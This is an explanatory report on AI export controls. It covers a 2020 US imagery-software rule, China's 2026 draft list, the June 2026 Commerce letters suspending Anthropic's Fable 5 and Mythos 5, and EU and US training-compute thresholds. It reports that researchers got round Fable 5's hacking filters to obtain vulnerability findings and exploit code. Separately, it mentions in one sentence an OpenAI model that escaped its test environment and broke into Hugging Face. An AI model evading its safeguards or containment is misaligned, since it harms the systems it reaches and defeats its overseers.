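The imagery control took effect on January 6, 2020, the day BIS published *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) and asked for comments. The Defense and State Departments agreed to the control, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Comments Requested on New Export Licensing Rule Affecting Imagery Analysis Software*, and exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada.

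The concern is easy to see. An army with thousands of satellite pictures and few analysts would benefit from software that learns to find missile launchers. But the entry did not mention armies or launchers. As Cooley's *Commerce Zooms in on AI Software for Geospatial Imagery Analysis* (2020) quotes it, the entry covered software "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds. A convolutional network is a type of image-recognition system that passes small filters across a picture to detect patterns, and a point cloud is a set of measured positions that together describe a surface. The software also had to do all of the following:

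1. Give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, so as to collect examples that do and do not show the object of interest.
2. Adjust the positive examples to a common scale, colour and rotation.
3. Train the network on both sets of examples.
4. Use the trained network to find the object in new images, by matching its rotational pattern with that of the examples.

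The entry covered only products that had all of these features. A finished program that recognised ships, but that customers could not train on anything else, would lack the first and third, though it might be just as useful to a navy. A program that customers operated by typing commands would lack the first. General-purpose tools for building neural networks were also outside the entry because they were not specially designed for imagery, even though a skilled programmer could adapt them to the same job.

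The entry also depended on one technical method, the convolutional network. In October 2020, nine months after the control began, researchers at Google showed that a transformer, a kind of network that needs no convolutions, could match the best convolutional networks at recognising images. An exporter who rebuilt the same product around a transformer could have argued that it was no longer on the list, even though it did the same job.

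The narrow wording let companies tell whether the entry applied to them, and it left out phone cameras and crop monitoring, which a broader phrase such as "software for recognising objects in images" would have covered. But BIS achieved that clarity by describing something close to a single product design, and it included very little about the ability that made the design worrying.

BIS put the software in a temporary class. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS amends regulations governing export and reexport of geospatial imaging software* (2020) explains that BIS created this class in 2012 for items that warranted control but had no place on the list yet. An entry in the class lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent class. BIS first extended the software's entry in January 2021, as the trade lawyer Stuart Seidel recorded, and extended it again a year later. BIS may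 extend an entry twice if the United States has proposed the item to a multilateral regime, and any further extension requires a special finding by the head of BIS.

No permanent entry followed, and the control ended in January 2023, three years after it began. The software then joined the residual class of ordinary commercial goods, which exporters can send to most countries without a licence. Requiring yearly renewal worked in one sense, because a control that failed to win foreign support ended without anyone having to repeal it, but a control that was still needed could have ended the same way.

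Hogan Lovells' *U.S. imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) noted that the rule did not appear to be directly tied to the search for emerging technologies. The later BIS count still appears to include it, as the single unilateral control that expired in January 2023.

### The dispute over pace

Critics in and around Congress thought BIS was failing to do what the law required. The most detailed complaint came in June 2021 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China. Its staff report *Unfinished Business* faulted the Commerce Department for not having produced the lists nearly three years after ECRA became law. The report argued that the delay mattered for investment as well as exports, because CFIUS relied on the same lists to decide which deals it could review.

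A group of senators pressed the department in a letter that November. Representative Michael McCaul of Texas, then the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made similar criticisms and argued more broadly that BIS let commercial interests outweigh security. On this view, until BIS imposed controls, Chinese companies could lawfully buy technology that Congress had wanted to protect.

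The Commerce Department replied in 2021 that it had issued four rules on emerging technologies and that more were coming. It also pointed to other measures, such as stricter rules on sales to foreign militaries. The four rules contained 37 controls, but only one covered AI, and BIS had not named any foundational technologies. Whether that was a reasonable start depended on whether Congress had asked for a finished list or a continuing process. Congress's phrase "regular, ongoing" favours BIS, but it hardly excuses the failure to name any foundational technologies.

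Industry groups worried more about the breadth of controls than about speed. Companies that commented on the 2018 notice asked BIS to control only specific technologies that foreign rivals could not supply, and to coordinate with other countries. Otherwise, they argued, customers would buy elsewhere, and American firms would lose the sales that pay for their research.

Universities had a further concern, because under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. Published results and fundamental research are exempt, but a laboratory that works with a company's unpublished methods might need a licence before a Chinese doctoral student could join the project. If BIS had controlled "computer vision" in 2019, hundreds of laboratories would have had to work out which of their projects were exempt.

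Cremean goes further than industry did in defending the slow pace on software. She argues that agencies have declined to impose substantial controls on AI software because many would be ineffective. She wants agencies to keep looking, since the technology may change, but she thinks any future control should be narrow. Her argument is persuasive for methods that anyone can read in a paper. It is less persuasive for the weights of an unreleased model (the numbers a developer obtains by training it), because a foreign rival cannot get those unless the developer publishes them or someone steals them.

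The critics' case is weakest on what rules BIS should have written if it had moved faster. None of the 14 categories was ready to become a rule, and urging BIS to hurry does not provide the missing descriptions. But without knowing the future, BIS could have published criteria and explained why it had rejected or postponed each candidate. Congress could then have distinguished careful restraint from inaction.

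### Where the time went

The evidence suggests that the missing definitions were a minor obstacle. Officials had to argue about whether a technology was emerging, foundational or both, although the legal consequences were the same. But BIS stopped drawing the distinction in May 2022, and the pace did not pick up afterwards. Its rules produced 38 controls between May 2019 and October 2021, and only nine between August 2022 and December 2024. Even without the 25 controls from the rule on chemicals, the earlier period had 13.

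Foreign availability takes longer to settle because it is a question of fact about other countries. Gonzalez and Koren write that a key to effective controls is setting them above the level that foreign suppliers can reach. They look for a product that is in fact available from a source outside the United States, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality. In 2015, BIS officials visited a Chinese company that made plasma etching machines, which carve circuits into chips, and a factory that was using one. BIS then lifted the national security control on that equipment. In 2023, it added controls on newer etching machines that were atomically precise and available only from Wassenaar members. A list of this kind requires repeated inspections of a market, and no market exists for a capability that nobody has built.

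The need for consensus explains more of the slowdown after 2022. Any of the Wassenaar Arrangement's 42 members, which include Russia, can block a new entry. The controls that BIS issued in August 2022 came from an agreement the members reached in December 2021, two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. After the invasion, agreement on important technologies became very hard to get. For the September 2024 controls, like-minded countries bypassed the consensus requirement by adopting the same entries through their own national laws. This is quicker than waiting for Russia to agree, but it still requires several governments to settle on the same wording.

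Open publication is a separate problem, which more time does not solve. US export rules generally do not cover information that is already public. AI researchers publish much of their work, and some companies release whole models for anyone to download. A control can therefore apply to a new method only until someone publishes it. If officials need two years to write the entry, someone has usually published the method by then.

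The control on imagery software applied from the first day, which suggests that BIS could move quickly when it wanted to. To do so, it accepted a temporary entry, almost no foreign support and a description that covered few products. For other technologies, most of the delay came from seeking lasting controls that other countries would also adopt.

### China's draft list of October 2026

China has a similar list of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and took comments until November 15. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 and require licences for the other 26. The prohibited group includes AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and the restricted group includes AI that helps find software vulnerabilities.

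Where BIS asked the public in 2018 how it might define AI technologies worth controlling, the Chinese draft arrived with numbers. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Chinese current-affairs magazine, reports that the core technology of a large model falls under the restriction if it meets any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets
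- the model's capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

Joining these conditions with "or" makes the entry hard to evade. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below the threshold in the second condition, but Rong places it in the global top ten, so it would meet the third. The ranking condition also can't go out of date like a fixed number, because the tenth-best model improves as models improve. But a model's rank depends on what rivals release and on whose ranking officials accept, so its developer cannot know it before training. A model could also drop out of the top ten and lose its restriction while remaining just as dangerous.

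The draft uses performance figures for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. One set covers technology that lets an agent break a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with at least 80% accuracy in dividing up the work and a 90% success rate on the subtasks. Another covers agents that can use at least 200 outside tools and choose the right one at least 90% of the time. A success rate means little until someone specifies the tasks, because an agent might succeed on 95% of simple office chores but only 40% of difficult programming jobs. The figures may also become outdated, since coding agents already work through long chains of steps.

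The draft exempts much of the technology that its numerical thresholds would otherwise cover. The controls do not apply to technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Of the four Chinese models that Rong checks against the new thresholds, three have open versions that would face no real restriction. The fourth, ERNIE 5.0, is a closed model with more than 2 trillion parameters and does not qualify for this exemption. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model over the internet. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the draft distinguishes access to a service from the transfer of the underlying technology or its deployment on servers abroad.

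This leaves models that a company wants to publish but has not yet released. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quote the ministry as saying that open-source releases of AI technology would qualify for automatic licensing. The Chinese government faced the same problem of openness as BIS and settled it largely in favour of publication. That leaves a large gap for a danger such as automated hacking, because nobody can withdraw a model once it is published.

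The Chinese ministries were faster mainly because they imposed a light duty before settling the definitions. From the day of the announcement, exporters had to register any transfer of a listed technology, including transfers already under way. DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by October 22, according to a state-media account that ChinaTechNews cites. Requiring registration does little harm if the draft's numbers turn out to be wrong, and the ministry learns from the forms which companies export what. BIS received only voluntary written comments in response to its 2018 notice.

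China has also been slow to finalize its lists. In August 2020 the ministries added their first AI entries, including one on "artificial intelligence interactive interface technology". Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* describes a December 2022 draft that would have narrowed this entry to interfaces for Chinese and minority languages. The final revision took another year. Covington's *China revises catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export* (2023) counts 34 deletions and four additions, which cut the catalogue from 164 items to 134.

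The purposes of the two lists only partly overlap. The American section is about national security, while Chinese officials and analysts also speak of keeping core technologies at home. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes a solar executive who welcomed the draft for opening up mature technologies while protecting advanced ones. A top-ten ranking works well for that aim but less well for safety. A technology is no longer worth keeping at home once competitors have something better, but a model that can write malicious code can still do harm when ten others can write it too.

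## Naming single models: the export-control letters of June 2026

The United States once wrote an export-control list entry for advanced AI models as a class. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mostly with exports of AI chips but also added an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091. The entry covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, except models whose developers had published the weights and closed models less powerful than the best published one. Exporters needed a licence for every destination, with an exception for many companies based in the United States or a close ally.

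The second exclusion was sensible because, as published models improved, the control would have stopped covering closed models that foreigners could match with a free download. But someone would have had to decide which published model was the most powerful. The entry also covered only the weights, so it did not affect customers who used a model over the internet without receiving a copy.

BIS never enforced any of this. It announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would drop the rule, but the text stayed in its regulations until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it, effective November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that BIS removed the entry for weights. When the Commerce Department wanted to restrict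 two powerful models in June 2026, it wrote to their developer rather than use that entry, which was still in the regulations but which BIS had already said it would drop.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that block requests related to hacking, including many harmless ones. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

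Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restriction.

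Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), whose authors represented a company that sued over the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how serious Amazon's finding was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's version from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. The company later reported that every model it tested, including its small and older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce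 the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models so that others could repeat the test. Lutnick's letter contained no evidence against the result.

On June 26, Lutnick partly relented. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that a second letter let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and also let Anthropic's foreign employees use it. Fable 5 stayed restricted although it had more safeguards. This makes sense if the worry was about who was using the models, because an annex to the letter named the approved users of Mythos 5, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that Lutnick kept the right to change the approved list "at any time".

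Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. Spencer Fane's lawyers list three commitments in the final letter: to detect and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or "should circumstances change", without specifying which circumstances.

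### The two legal grounds

The June 12 letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a specified export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter.

One was the interim power in ECRA, at 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1). In FindLaw's text, the Secretary may impose interim controls by "informing a person that a license is required for export". This plainly allows a control on one company. But the provision applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which sets up the interagency search with its period for public comment. On its natural reading, the Secretary may act before writing a regulation, but only after the agencies have identified the technology. In a letter of June 18, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026),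 four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the required process before treating the models as an emerging technology and, if not, what entitled it to skip it.

The other ground was 15 CFR 744.22, a regulation BIS wrote in January 2021 to keep American goods and technology from foreign military intelligence services. Its first paragraph works like an ordinary trigger, requiring a licence if an exporter knows that an item is meant for military-intelligence use in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a few embargoed countries such as Iran. Paragraph (b) relies on BIS's judgement of the risk instead of the exporter's knowledge. As PocketLaw reproduces it, BIS may tell a company by "specific notice" that it needs a licence for specific exports because there is "an unacceptable risk" of such use or of diversion to such users.

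A letter avoids public rulemaking because, in legal form, it only applies an existing, published BIS regulation to one exporter's transactions. It takes effect on delivery, and BIS does not have to publish it or ask for comments.

BIS had used such letters for years, mainly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, they often precede broader public restrictions. In August 2022, BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its two best AI chips to China. Only Nvidia had to act on that letter, but in October BIS published a rule with performance figures that applied to every chipmaker, so Nvidia's competitors also had numbers to design around. No such rule followed the June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

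### Whether export law reaches a model on a server

Much of the legal criticism concerns whether remote use of a model counts as an "export". A customer in Toronto who uses Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the agency's website. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote access, so the bill's supporters evidently thought that BIS lacked the power Lutnick used. The bill was still pending at the end of June.

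BIS took a more conventional route in November, in the same rule that abolished the entry for weights. To stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, it required a licence for the chips themselves when the exporter knows they are going to a data centre that will supply such companies with more than a stated amount of computing power. BIS did not have to call the rental an export because the chips cross a border, whereas nothing physical leaves the country when someone in Toronto uses a model that runs in the United States.

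For foreigners inside the United States, the legal test is whether a company has "released" technology or source code to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access alone is not a release. According to the essay, Commerce will probably respond that access gives the technology away gradually through distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers.

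The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source code, but the rule on releases inside the United States expressly excludes object code. The comparison seems right for an ordinary customer who asks a few hundred questions, but less convincing for a rival laboratory that sends millions to copy the model. Lutnick's order did not distinguish between them.

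A second dispute is over what the "technology" was. Export rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some item. Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. The definition contains the word "models", but it has since at least 1996, long before anyone sold access to a large language model. Rozenshtein thinks weights fit the definition best. However, a control on weights alone would have restricted Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem, but not the customers.

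He also raises the possibility that a model's answers are technology, since working attack code might count as information needed to use software for cyberattacks. This is the most promising theory for the government because the user does receive the answer, which avoids the problem of release. But it would support a control on dangerous answers, whereas Lutnick restricted the whole model, including harmless uses such as help with spreadsheets. To justify that, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

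Critics of the order also make a weak argument. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might have relied on an exemption for software that is already widely disseminated. This seems to conflict with the essay's main point, because if customers never receive the model, it is hard to say that Anthropic has disseminated it.

The order's geographic reach is the hardest part to defend. The regulation concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide. The government could reply that the regulation also covers diversion. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account with a Canadian address, and Anthropic could not have told the officer from a Canadian programmer, so a ban limited to the listed countries would not have kept such officers out. But the same reasoning would justify a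 worldwide ban on almost anything sold online, and Commerce showed two weeks later that it could separate some users from others.

Much of the case for the order therefore rests on the facts. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 used the same underlying model, and the public had been using it for three days. If Amazon's technique had fully unlocked those abilities, waiting months for a rulemaking could have let attackers do irreversible damage, while a mistaken suspension could end within weeks, as this one did. Even Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

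If Anthropic's tests were sound, though, the technique made very little new capability available. Kimi K2.7, made by a Chinese company, was one of the models that reproduced the exploit demonstration. The order would then have kept from China's intelligence services something they could already get at home. ECRA requires officials to consider foreign development before they list a technology, which would have meant considering Kimi. The R Street Institute adds that the order did not prevent an American user from forwarding the model's answers to a foreigner.

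### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic complied with the directive and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, has Canadian software developers working from Canada who could not do their jobs without Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). On June 23, Legion asked the federal court in Washington, DC, to cancel the directive and said it would seek a preliminary order blocking its enforcement.

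Legion argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA. It had good reason to make this argument, because ECRA exempts export-control decisions from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Courts will therefore seldom ask whether such a decision was reasonable, and a challenger mostly has to show that the agency had no power to act or that it violated the Constitution.

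The court never decided whether remote access is an export, because Legion dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) recorded at the end of July. *Legion LegalTech v. United States* therefore set no precedent, and the next company to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty. That company may also be harmed before it can get a ruling. The controls lasted 18 days, which is very little time for a court to hear even an urgent case but long enough to hurt a small company that depends on one supplier.

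### A name in place of a line

Using a model's name as the trigger has advantages. Anthropic could tell that Fable 5 was covered without estimating training compute or interpreting a phrase such as "serious risk". The government did not have to predict anything, because it could wait until a model existed and a particular worry arose. Naming a model can also be faster, since no list entry under the emerging-technology programme has taken effect within days of the event that prompted it.

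Even naming a model can leave a rule's scope unclear. The sentence Bloomberg quoted refers to "the Mythos or Fable models", while the Harvard essay quotes another passage that names Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Lawyers could dispute whether a retrained version, or a successor sold as Fable 6, needed a licence. A developer could avoid a requirement limited to the named versions by releasing a new one, but a requirement covering the whole family would also have applied to a later and much safer model.

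The more serious weakness is that developers whose models are not named cannot tell what would trigger a restriction. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both stayed on sale, although Anthropic said they could find the same vulnerabilities. An engineer at another company who read the June 12 letter could not have worked out whether the government objected to the model's skill at hacking, the weakness of its filters, the number of people using it or the way Anthropic had responded to a phone call. Each would call for a different precaution. The members of Congress asked Commerce how other developers could judge whether their own systems might be next, and what criteria it would use to lift the restriction.

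Without a public criterion, outsiders also cannot tell a security decision from a grudge. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The R Street Institute reads the June order as selective treatment of a disfavoured firm. Commerce may have had sound technical reasons, but it cannot rebut the charge with a letter that gives none. In a September interview reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick said the administration trusted the company again because "they've done what we asked", which gives other developers no standard on which to build a compliance programme.

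The letter probably influenced other companies too. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had received no known order, and Executive Order 14409, issued on June 2, had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best products in an evening. The law firm HSF Kramer doubts that a review is voluntary when the alternative may be a sudden export control. Such a vague threat can make developers more careful, but as much about their relations with officials as about their models.

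Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has identified the technical parameters that worry it, it could turn such a letter into a rule by publishing them in the 0Y521 series, the temporary class that once held the software for analysing satellite images. The entry would apply to every developer and be almost as quick to issue as a letter. Until then, a letter could apply for the first few weeks, as one did for Nvidia's chips in 2022.

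Choosing the parameters would be difficult. Engineers can measure a chip's speed, but the concern in June was what a model would do once somebody had defeated its filters. An entry could specify success at a set of hacking tasks with the filters off. That would have covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 equally, since they share a model, and ignored Fable 5's safeguards. An entry that also tested the filters would need a way to grade a bypass. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting one, which would score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. If older models really could do the same work, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first measure.

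A published entry would also leave unresolved the dispute over whether using a model over the internet is an export. If it is not, a new entry for Fable-class models would restrict the movement of their weights but still let foreign customers log in, as ECCN 4E091 would have done. In that case, BIS could not stop them, however well it chose the entry's parameters, unless Congress passed something like the Remote Access Security Act.

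## How training-compute thresholds work and which models they catch

A training-compute threshold gives every developer a number to plan around, which the June 2026 letter to Anthropic did not. A company calculates how many arithmetic operations training will take and compares the total with the figure in the law.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, however long the training takes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At full speed, one chip would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 in a week would take roughly 53,000 chips.

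For most language models, a developer can estimate the total before training from two planned quantities:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations), *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

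Suppose a company plans a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations to train. That is more than three times the EU threshold of 10^25 but only a little over a third of the 10^26 that California and New York use.

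The formula overestimates training compute if *N* includes idle parameters, and many recent models use only a small part of the network for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct *N* is 37 billion, which gives 3.3 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25, well above it.

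A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. Training the 400-billion-parameter model would take 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips about 53 days at half their peak speed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a developer use either method if it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. An error of that size would not bring an estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 below the 10^25 threshold, but a model estimated at 9 × 10^24 could have a true total as high as 1.2 × 10^25.

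The Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the main training run, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and generating private synthetic data, even data the developer discards. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and research that only informed its engineers.

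Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, known as pre-training. They point out that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much computation, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. They add that developers fine-tune so often that recounting each time would be a burden. The Commission's rule takes more work to follow, but it is harder to evade. If only pre-training counted, a developer could stop that run just below the threshold and call the rest of the training something else.

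### The thresholds in law

Five thresholds have mattered most in American and European law. They differ in what they require as well as in where they sit.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | What a developer above it must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 | Tell the federal government about its training plans, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests |
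| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23, as a guideline | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10^25, as a presumption | Same dates | Also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft |
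| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents; if annual revenue exceeds $500 million, also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26, plus annual revenue above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours |

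The company with the 400-billion-parameter model would therefore have the full set of duties in Europe and none under the two state laws. Executive Order 14110 would not have covered the model either, unless the company had trained it mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order's threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower because they are usually much smaller than chatbots, and even a small one might help someone design a pathogen.

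In Europe, 10^23 FLOP of training compute is only a guide to whether a model is "general-purpose". The model must also be able to generate language, or turn text into images or video, and a model that does only one narrow job doesn't count. The Commission's examples of excluded models include a chess program and a speech transcriber, each trained with 10^24 FLOP. The category is still large. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be.

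The Act's test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model above the 10^25 threshold has them unless the developer proves otherwise, for example with actual or forecast test scores. Promising good safeguards is not enough, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that the model lacks it. The duties continue while the Commission considers the developer's arguments.

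Developers can contest the presumption, which lets older designs drop out. A company that released the 400-billion-parameter model today could argue that the model is far from the most advanced, and the Commission says it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because developers have good reason to ask for an exemption but none to ask for designation, the Commission must itself find the models below the threshold that qualify.

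Compute thresholds do best on timing. A developer must estimate the total before the main training run begins, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross 10^25 FLOP. This duty survived the Act's recent amendments, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the text as of July 27, 2026. None of the changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) move the threshold.

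However, early notice does not guarantee that the other duties apply during training, because the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (Zhang Ying, 2026) argues that this leaves a gap for models that a company never intended to release. During an internal test in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such a model may be far above the 10^25 threshold and still arguably outside the rules. The Commission narrows the gap by treating a model as on the market once a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service, but a test would not obviously count as such a use.

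### Fine-tuned and derived models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people may alter it. Treating each altered copy as a new model above the threshold would put the same duties on a student as on Meta, but a law that ignored alterations would miss a company that made a published model far more capable.

If the original developer keeps training a model, the European Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new computation to the old. Anyone else who modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning typically takes about 1% of the original compute, so very few modifications come close, and the Commission describes the rule as mainly a provision for the future.

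The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that such a company must document only what it changed. But if the original model counted as having systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company must notify the Commission and manage those risks.

Companies often do not know how much computation went into a model they download. If they cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. Oddly, someone who uses 5 × 10^24 operations to modify the 400-billion-parameter model has no duties if Meta or another developer has published the model's training compute, but takes on the full duties if it has not been published.

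The one-third rule can also let a model cross 10^25 FLOP without anyone having to report it. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and another trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the second company does not count as the developer because it added less than a third of the original compute. The first company's model is still below the threshold. If the first company had done all the training, it would have had to notify the Commission.

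Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's answers, leaves a wider gap. The Commission counts the computation used to produce those answers, if they are not public, but not the computation used to train the large model. Training a one-trillion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 operations. Having it write a trillion tokens takes only about 2 × 10^24, partly because producing text doesn't require adjusting the parameters. A small model could therefore gain much of the large model's skill while its own total stayed under 10^25. This matters mainly if the developer keeps the large model to itself, because the rules would cover that model directly if it were sold in Europe.

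### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. They defend it as an easy initial filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, and they argue that it has practical advantages other measures lack.

A developer can easily calculate training compute as a single number, and can do so before training, while there is still time to secure the computers against thieves. A company that rents out computing power can also check the figure without seeing the customer's data or design, because it knows how many chips the customer used and for how long.

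Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who cuts training compute to stay under a threshold generally gets a weaker and therefore less dangerous model. A developer might, however, lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model any less capable. The cost of training also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimated that training with 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in chip time and 10^26 about $70 million, which kept university laboratories and most start-ups out of scope.

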